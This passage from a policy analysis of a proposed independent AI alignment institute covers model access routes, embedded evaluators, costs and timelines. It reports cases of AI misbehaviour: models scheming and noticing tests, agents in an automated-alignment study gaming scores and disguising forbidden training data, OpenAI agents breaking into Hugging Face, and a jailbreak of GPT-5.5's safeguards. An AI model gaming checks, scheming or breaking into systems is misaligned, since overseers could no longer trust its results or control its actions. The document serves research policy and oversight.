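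Real behaviour may emerge gradually, or come and go, which would make the search much harder. No frontier developer offers outsiders anything like this experiment. The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November 2026 can question some saved versions and see some of the training data, but OpenAI has not announced that they may retrain a model without the data they suspect.

A public project could also change its training to suit research. The director could ask the Swiss team to save more versions of the model at a stage that interests her, or to train two copies that differ in only one respect. A company preparing a product launch would rarely agree to that.

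Publicly trained models won't help her if they are too weak to misbehave in the way she wants to study. She could deliberately train one to misbehave, but would then have to show that misbehaviour that arises by accident works the same way. She would also depend on another public body's budget and on American chips. Switzerland's Apertus was trained on a supercomputer with Nvidia processors, and in January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped the country's purchases of them, though the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

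### A legal right of access

A law could give the institute access to the closed models that most people use, which open-weight and public models don't provide. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

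The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It could appoint researchers from an alignment institute, who might then examine a model against its developer's wishes. But they would have to work on the Commission's question instead of their own and keep confidential information secret, and they would presumably lose access when the evaluation ended. The Act does not mention weights or fine-tuning in this context, so a developer could argue that access through an interface was enough. The power would be much less useful to an institute's director than to a regulator deciding whether a company broke the rules.

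The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, is a better pattern. Researchers choose their own question about systemic risks in the EU, and a national regulator can vet them and then order a very large platform to give them the data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025.

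A similar right to study AI models would suit a director-led institute well, because neither a minister nor a developer would choose the research topic. But it would be harder to enforce, because a platform can copy some records and send them to researchers, whereas an experiment on a frontier model needs computers, engineers and protection against theft. Almost everything about such a model is also a trade secret, so a developer could object to nearly every request.

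A dispute over access could last so long that the model is obsolete by the time the institute wins. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years.

Britain is no longer bound by EU law, but it has a precedent in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers give researchers a right to information from online services for research on internet safety. Parliament could include a similar provision for AI in the safety bill that MPs have called for.

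No national law can fully bind a foreign company, because a developer can keep its model off the market. In 2024, Meta withheld an image-processing Llama model from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law covering models sold in Europe might not have applied to it.

A developer might also face contradictory orders. Suppose a British law had required Anthropic to give researchers access to Fable 5 in June 2026, when the American government forbade it to give any foreigner access. Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the American order, because breaking American export law can lead to prison, while Britain would probably have imposed a fine. A legal right to access would therefore help a European institute most when a company was reluctant to give access but not forbidden to. It would help an American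 institute more, because the main developers are American.

### Querying weights without copying them

The developers' best reason for refusing deep access is that someone might steal the weights. A secure facility could largely remove that reason. A researcher would write a program, such as one that records the model's internal states during a thousand conversations. The facility would run the program on the closed model, check the results and release only what the developer had agreed to.

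Medical researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY, a British system, lets them study the health records of most people in England without handing the records over. They write their analysis code using invented data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. In AI, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers run experiments on large open-weight models hosted on shared machines, including reading or changing the models' internal states. Much of the necessary software therefore exists, but no developer has put a closed frontier model into a public facility of this kind.

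Such a facility can also keep the researcher's questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with a biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff on a different test, where "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". These examples show that secret tests are practical, but they give little evidence about whether a researcher could spend weeks retraining a frontier model under the same protection.

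Checking the results is hard because enough answers can reveal part of a model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the interface that OpenAI sold to customers. A model's internal states reveal more than its answers do, so a facility would have to limit how much of them it released, but alignment researchers often need them in large amounts.

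If the developer runs the facility that holds the model weights, it can end the research by shutting the facility down. To prevent that, a contract could require the developer to deposit a copy of each model with a neutral operator for ten years, and allow the developer to suspend access only for a few stated reasons, such as a security breach. The institute would then depend on the operator and the courts. But the operator would have to protect the weights as well as the developer does, possibly against foreign intelligence services. An American export order could also still stop foreigners from using them.

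A developer would also need a reason to sign. A government could make the deposit a condition of public contracts or of planning permission for a data centre. AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, offers a more voluntary incentive. According to MINT Research, it has defined four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. A company that wanted customers or insurers to trust its models might give auditors more access to them to reach a higher level.

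### Evaluators inside the companies

Researchers could go to the developer instead of sending experiments to a facility. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but have a desk and a computer at the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge first. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed, promising evaluators "employee-like access".

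Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, though so far mainly for one organisation. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

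Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators themselves, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave.

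OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will have six people at the company for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro.

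An alignment institute would want to do much of this work. Apollo can question versions of models saved partway through training, and see the rewards and recorded reasoning from training runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce can read the models' unedited reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally.

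It still falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on every request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full report. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

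Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are restricted too. Its evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. They may publish what they learn this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

The same article quotes three safety researchers, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, arguing that these rules make it easy for the company to hide things. They are hardly neutral, since OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information in an outside safety project. But employees who know about those dismissals may be careful about what they say even to an approved assessor.

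Publication has been the most difficult point. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after their chief executives had promised evaluators independence. Anthropic called this an inaccurate description of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Some contracts already bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

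A developer with even a narrow right to remove information can cut the most important findings. METR investigated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research, and concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this acceleration. Readers saw METR's conclusion without some of the findings that had most influenced it.

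Evaluators also soften their own reports without being threatened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but needed six, and received a more complete set of records only on their last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected how they wrote and edited the report.

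A government institute can also depend on developers' goodwill. AISI found a general way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI said it had fixed the fault. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was then unable to check the final version properly, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

A director-led institute could try to negotiate better terms. It could accept a security check on its staff but insist on choosing them itself, and ask for several years' access instead of six weeks. It could also ask for an outside arbitrator, since Transluce's complaints go to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Public funding would help a little, because an institute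 that didn't need the developer's money could walk away. But Transluce is already unpaid and still had to accept the restrictions.

The agreed scope would be a problem for a director even if the terms were generous. Apollo has a few months to assess four claims. A director who noticed something more interesting in the second month would need OpenAI's permission to pursue it. The companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would force an institute to divide its staff if it wanted to compare models.

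### Does the work need the newest models?

The table leaves out ordinary use because any institute can buy it when a model is on general sale. For embedded evaluators, the table lists the terms announced by late November 2026.

| Route | Without safeguards | Internal states | Fine-tuning | Copy of the weights | Training records | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No, about four to seven months behind |
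| Publicly trained models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Apertus and OLMo | No, further behind |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear | Unlikely | Documents the Commission demands | Only those on the EU market |
| Secure facility | If agreed | If agreed | If agreed | No | If deposited | If deposited |
| Embedded evaluators | In some cases | In some cases | Not announced | No | Selected ones | Some, including unreleased ones |

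An institute that relied on open-weight and public models would need nobody's permission. It would have every kind of access to those models, but not to the newest ones. Whether it could do first-rate alignment research depends on how much the newest models matter for that work.

The institute may need access to closed models because misalignment may change as models improve. A test that detects clumsy deception may miss more skilful deception. Developers also keep changing how they train models, so an explanation based on last year's method may not apply to this year's. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply outside the test settings. Applying results from an open-weight model to a stronger closed one adds to this difficulty.

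The gap could also matter more without getting longer. If AI systems speed up AI research and the doubling time falls from four months to two, a four-month lag would span two doublings instead of one. An institute would then be studying models much weaker than the ones people were worried about.

However, early access often saves less time than one might think. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained two closed models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that o3's rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Outsiders could not have retrained o3 without OpenAI's permission. But a little over four months after OpenAI published the result, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores slightly higher than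 o3 on Epoch AI's index. Anyone with enough computing power could then try the method on a model of similar ability.

The original experiment also had a weakness that newer models would not have fixed. OpenAI acknowledged that o3 might have behaved better partly because it had become better at noticing tests. To find out how much of the improvement came from noticing tests, a researcher needs to examine the model's internals and vary its training, which is easier with an open-weight model than with the latest closed one.

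A useful theory of misalignment should apply to more than one generation of models. A director could develop hers on open-weight models and publish a prediction about the next closed one, for example that a certain kind of reward will make it conceal its mistakes. AISI or an embedded evaluator could test the prediction soon after the model appeared. If nobody with access was willing to, she could test it herself on the next comparable open-weight model, probably within a year. She would still need access to a closed model to study behaviour that no weaker model shows, but a few weeks a year might be enough, and that is easier to negotiate than a permanent desk at OpenAI.

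## What would it cost, and how soon could it start?

An institute that mostly studied open-weight models would not need a developer's permission, but it would have to compete with developers for researchers and pay for computers to run the models. With five directors and a hundred researchers, it would cost roughly £33 million a year, about half as much as AISI. It could start work in about a year if an existing research organisation hosted it. If it waited for its own law, as ARIA did, it could take four years to start.

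### What existing institutes cost

In its annual report, the science ministry (DSIT, 2026) sets aside £240 million for AISI over the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million a year that Mint reported. Both annual figures are totals, which presumably cover computing and grants as well as staff. The ministry's chart of its 2025–26 spending doesn't show AISI separately.

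The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 employees, including people who work on policy, operations and national security, according to *Director AISI*, its job advertisement from June 2026. It therefore spends about £330,000 per employee. Press reports give a total of about 100, which would put spending at £660,000 per employee, but that is roughly the number of technical staff.

The American institute's $10 million a year is worth about £7.5 million. NIST may pay for some shared costs, such as buildings, from its own budget.

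The Max Planck Society's institutes and facilities cost an average of €26 million (roughly £22 million) a year each. That average includes some very expensive equipment, such as experimental fusion reactors, so a typical institute probably costs less. An alignment institute would need a lot of computing, but no reactor.

An organisation's total spending can be a misleading guide to its staff costs. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), it spent £152 million in 2025–26, more than twice AISI's budget, but only £10.4 million of that went on its own staff. Most of the rest paid for research by other organisations.

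### What researchers earn

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most of its researchers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, about half is ordinary civil service salary (£74,605) and the rest is a "technical allowance", according to its September 2026 advertisement *Misuse Red Team*. The employer's pension contribution is a generous 28.97 per cent, but only of the ordinary salary.

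The AI Security Institute's job advert, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000, while the director, who shares the leadership equally, could expect £100,000 to £162,500. So the government will pay a lot for a senior scientist even inside a ministry. ARIA, which is outside the ministry, pays its chief executive even more, but its median employee earns £92,925.

| Post | Annual pay | Other benefits |
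|---|---|---|
| AISI researcher | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension contribution of up to about £21,600 |
| AISI chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 | Pension contribution of about £67,000 |
| ARIA chief executive | £380,000–£385,000 | Performance pay of £40,000–£45,000 |
| Max Planck director | From roughly €100,000, the top grade for German professors | Negotiated supplements and a secure post |
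| Alignment researcher at a developer | Roughly $300,000–$500,000 in 2025 advertisements | Shares, sometimes worth far more than the salary |

Slow hiring can lose a candidate as easily as low pay. Employers in this field normally take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The British civil service usually has to hold a fair and open competition, which takes much longer. The law lets the Commission make exceptions, and AISI asked it for help in 2024.

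The Commission responded by giving AISI a "class approval", which let it hire a small number of people for agreed types of job without seeking an exception for each one. In return, AISI had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission later raised AISI's allowance and gave other organisations similar approvals.

These exceptions are for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of alignment among AISI's appointments, and a 24-month term for the head of testing. Two years is enough to build a good test, but a department working on the theory of neural networks would need longer. An institute outside the civil service could offer longer contracts without needing an exception.

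### What are autonomy and mission worth?

AISI has hired well despite paying less than AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Xander Davies, an American who leads its red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The Indian Express reports that many employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

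A researcher on AISI's highest ordinary salary earns about $195,000, so someone who could earn $300,000 to $500,000 at a developer gives up at least $100,000 a year, plus shares. The shares can be worth more than the lost salary. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to the same report.

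But all of these people accepted the offer, and nobody knows how many others saw the salary and never applied. AISI also offers things an alignment institute might lack, such as early access to new models and a direct line to the Prime Minister. Its advertisement promises "Freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and opportunities to publish, both of which a director-led institute could match or improve on.

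Geoffrey Irving's move from AISI to Resolution doesn't show how much autonomy is worth either, because Resolution offered both more autonomy and more money.

Autonomy probably matters most to recruits who have given up something they can't easily get back, such as a job and shares at an AI developer. They would want to know that a minister couldn't remove them in their first week, the way the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns.

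### The computing bill

Most experiments are cheap, but training a large model is expensive. The prices below assume that the institute rents Nvidia H200 chips, which are common in AI research, for $3 an hour each. Cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025. The prices also assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its advertised maximum.

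Fine-tuning an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶), or about 4 × 10¹⁹, operations. One chip would need about 29 hours to do this, at a cost of less than $90. The model is too large for one chip, so several would share the work, but the total cost would be similar.

| Job | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model once | 29 | $90 |
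| Running a trillion-parameter model on eight chips for a year | 70,000 | $210,000 |
| Training a model the size of Apertus | 4.2 million | $12.5 million |
| Training a model on the scale of GPT-5 | 46 million | $138 million |

Each training figure covers only one successful run and excludes failed attempts, data preparation and staff. The GPT-5 figure also rests on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the number of operations used in training.

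Free time on public supercomputers could reduce the institute's costs. The British government's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on several, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025. If nobody else used it, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, which are of about the same generation as the H200, could train a model the size of Apertus in a month or one on the scale of GPT-5 in almost a year. The government has committed £1 billion to expanding the Resource's capacity twentyfold, according to DSIT. But whoever allocated the time could also take it away, so an institute that wanted to stay independent would need either a guaranteed share or enough money to rent chips elsewhere.

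### Could AI do the research more cheaply?

An institute could also spend less on researchers and more on computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents do one kind of alignment research. Two of the three work with Anthropic, and the agents were copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

They chose ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with whatever a user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents tried to retrain a small open-weight model so that it failed less often. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it and trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

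The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On each test, this was

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

If a model was honest 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these results across three to five tests. Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others.

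The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not train the model on a stronger model's answers. Another copy of Claude checked their code before each run. A method didn't count if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the agents' leading method improved the model on an extra test they hadn't been told about. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations, the retrained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

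Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and could not see how their idea performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. Researchers at frontier companies might also have produced better ideas. But agents cost far less per hour. Each costs about $4 an hour in fees for using Claude, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

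In an early experiment closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the score is weak evidence of alignment in general.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in case it scored higher by chance. Others tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might escape it.

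### Should money move from people to computing?

At ARIA's average staff cost of about £145,000, the money for one researcher would pay for three agents running day and night, even if each also used a whole H200. For problems with good tests, some of the money for researchers should probably be spent on agents instead.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that people can already measure. Experts agree fairly well about how to test models, and an agent working on those tests has a score to improve. The institute would exist mainly for problems whose answers no program can score, such as whether a theorem about simple networks tells us anything about real ones.

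*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, explains why extending the method could be dangerous. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, where even experts find it hard to tell good work from bad. Automated researchers could make systematic mistakes on these tasks without intending to deceive, and both people and other agents might miss them. Developers would then believe that a new system was safe when it was not. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous, because everyone would know that the problem was still unsolved.

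Agents may also reduce the variety of research that makes it worthwhile to have several directors. When agents developed methods to address models' habit of agreeing with users, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic technique, which already dominated the literature. Chen and colleagues found that agents could produce more original methods if a judge rejected familiar ones, though the results were mixed. If five directors all used the same agents, their programmes might fail for the same reason.

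The agents would also make the institute depend on a developer again. An institute that replaced half its staff with Claude would have to stop half its work if Anthropic or the American government cut off access, as happened with Fable 5. It could keep an open-weight agent in reserve, but that agent would be less capable. The institute would also be using a company's model to study whether that company's models are trustworthy.

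A director could still do well with a smaller group. She would choose the problem, build the tests and check surprising results, while AI agents tried hundreds of methods. Her group would need fewer people to run experiments and more who were good at finding mistakes. But running experiments is often how junior researchers learn to judge research. If the institute stopped hiring them, it would have fewer candidates to replace its directors in 20 years.

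With a core grant, nobody has to decide in advance how to divide spending between agents and staff. One director could spend most of her money on agents, another could hire mathematicians, and either could change the split the following year.

### A budget for five directors

Suppose each director has 20 researchers and engineers. The average researcher costs £145,000 a year, including pension contributions and employer's taxes, which is about what ARIA pays per full-time member of staff. The institute rents four chips per researcher all year and does not train large models from scratch. One pound buys $1.34.

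| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 5 at £300,000 | £1.5 million |
| Researchers and engineers | 100 at £145,000 | £14.5 million |
| Support staff, including safety and security | 30 at £80,000 | £2.4 million |
| Chips | 400 at $3 an hour | £7.8 million |
| Fees for closed models and agents | £20,000 per researcher | £2.0 million |
| Building, equipment, travel and outside reviews | £35,000 for each of 135 people | £4.7 million |
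| **Total** | | **£32.9 million** |

Resolution's full grant would fund this institute for about three and a half years. The costs of support staff, buildings and fees are guesses, and a site that could withstand state hackers would cost much more. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones affect the estimate.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Double the directors' pay | £34.4 million |
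| Double the number of chips, or their price | £40.7 million |
| Train a model the size of Apertus every year | £42.2 million |
| Double the researchers' pay | £47.4 million |
| Give each director 40 researchers instead of 20, with chips and fees to match | £60.7 million |
| Train a model on the scale of GPT-5 every year | £136 million |

Training a frontier-scale model would add the most to the total cost, and would turn the institute into a different kind of organisation. The size of the departments has the next largest effect on cost.

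Paying directors well would cost little because there are only five of them, but matching developers' pay for everyone else would be expensive. Even doubling researchers' pay would bring their salaries only to about the bottom of the developers' range, and they still wouldn't receive shares. A government with limited money could pay the directors about as much as ARIA's chief executive, keep their departments small and rely on autonomy to attract the other staff.

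### How soon could it start?

In April 2023, the British government created the taskforce that later became AISI. It had a chair by June and published its first progress report in September (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). It became an institute in November and published its first test results the following May, 13 months after it started. It could move this quickly partly because it was inside a ministry and needed no law of its own.

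ARIA took much longer, opening its first large funding calls in 2024, about four years after the government promised such an agency in its March 2020 budget. Parliament passed the Act creating it in February 2022, and it formally came into existence in January 2023. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, wrote that ARIA was "out of our startup phase".

The Max Planck Society can start an institute faster because it already has a legal form, a budget and a way of choosing directors. Its Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum opened in 2019, roughly a year after the plan became public, with two founding directors and no permanent building. Before that, the Society had needed time to decide that the field deserved an institute.

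An alignment institute could do something similar. An existing research organisation outside the ministry could host the first two directors and a few junior groups, who would rent chips and use open-weight models. They could publish their first results within about a year of the announcement if the directors moved quickly. Parliament could pass a founding law in the meantime, but the government would have to introduce the bill at the start so that the promise of independence didn't lapse, as it did for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

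Even a year may be too long. If the length of job that AI systems can finish doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours now to 128 hours, about three working weeks, in a year. Over the four years that ARIA took, it would grow 4,096-fold. That figure is too speculative to take literally, but research questions chosen today could look very dated by then.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV. A company on that timetable can't wait years for an institute's first theory. If AI systems begin developing their successors before the institute hires its second director, it may have no influence on the systems that matter most.

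But forecasts of fast progress could be wrong, and AISI called its warning highly uncertain. If progress slows, governments will regret not having started long-term research in 2027. If it stays fast, they will need people outside the companies that run automated researchers who can check what those systems produce. Two directors and their first groups could do some of this checking long before the institute was complete.

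The institute's annual budget could instead fund about 73 grants at the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000, and those researchers could start within months. Anyone confident that the next two years will be decisive should prefer the grants. A less certain government could spend most of the first year's money on grants while it looks for directors, and invite the best recipients to apply.
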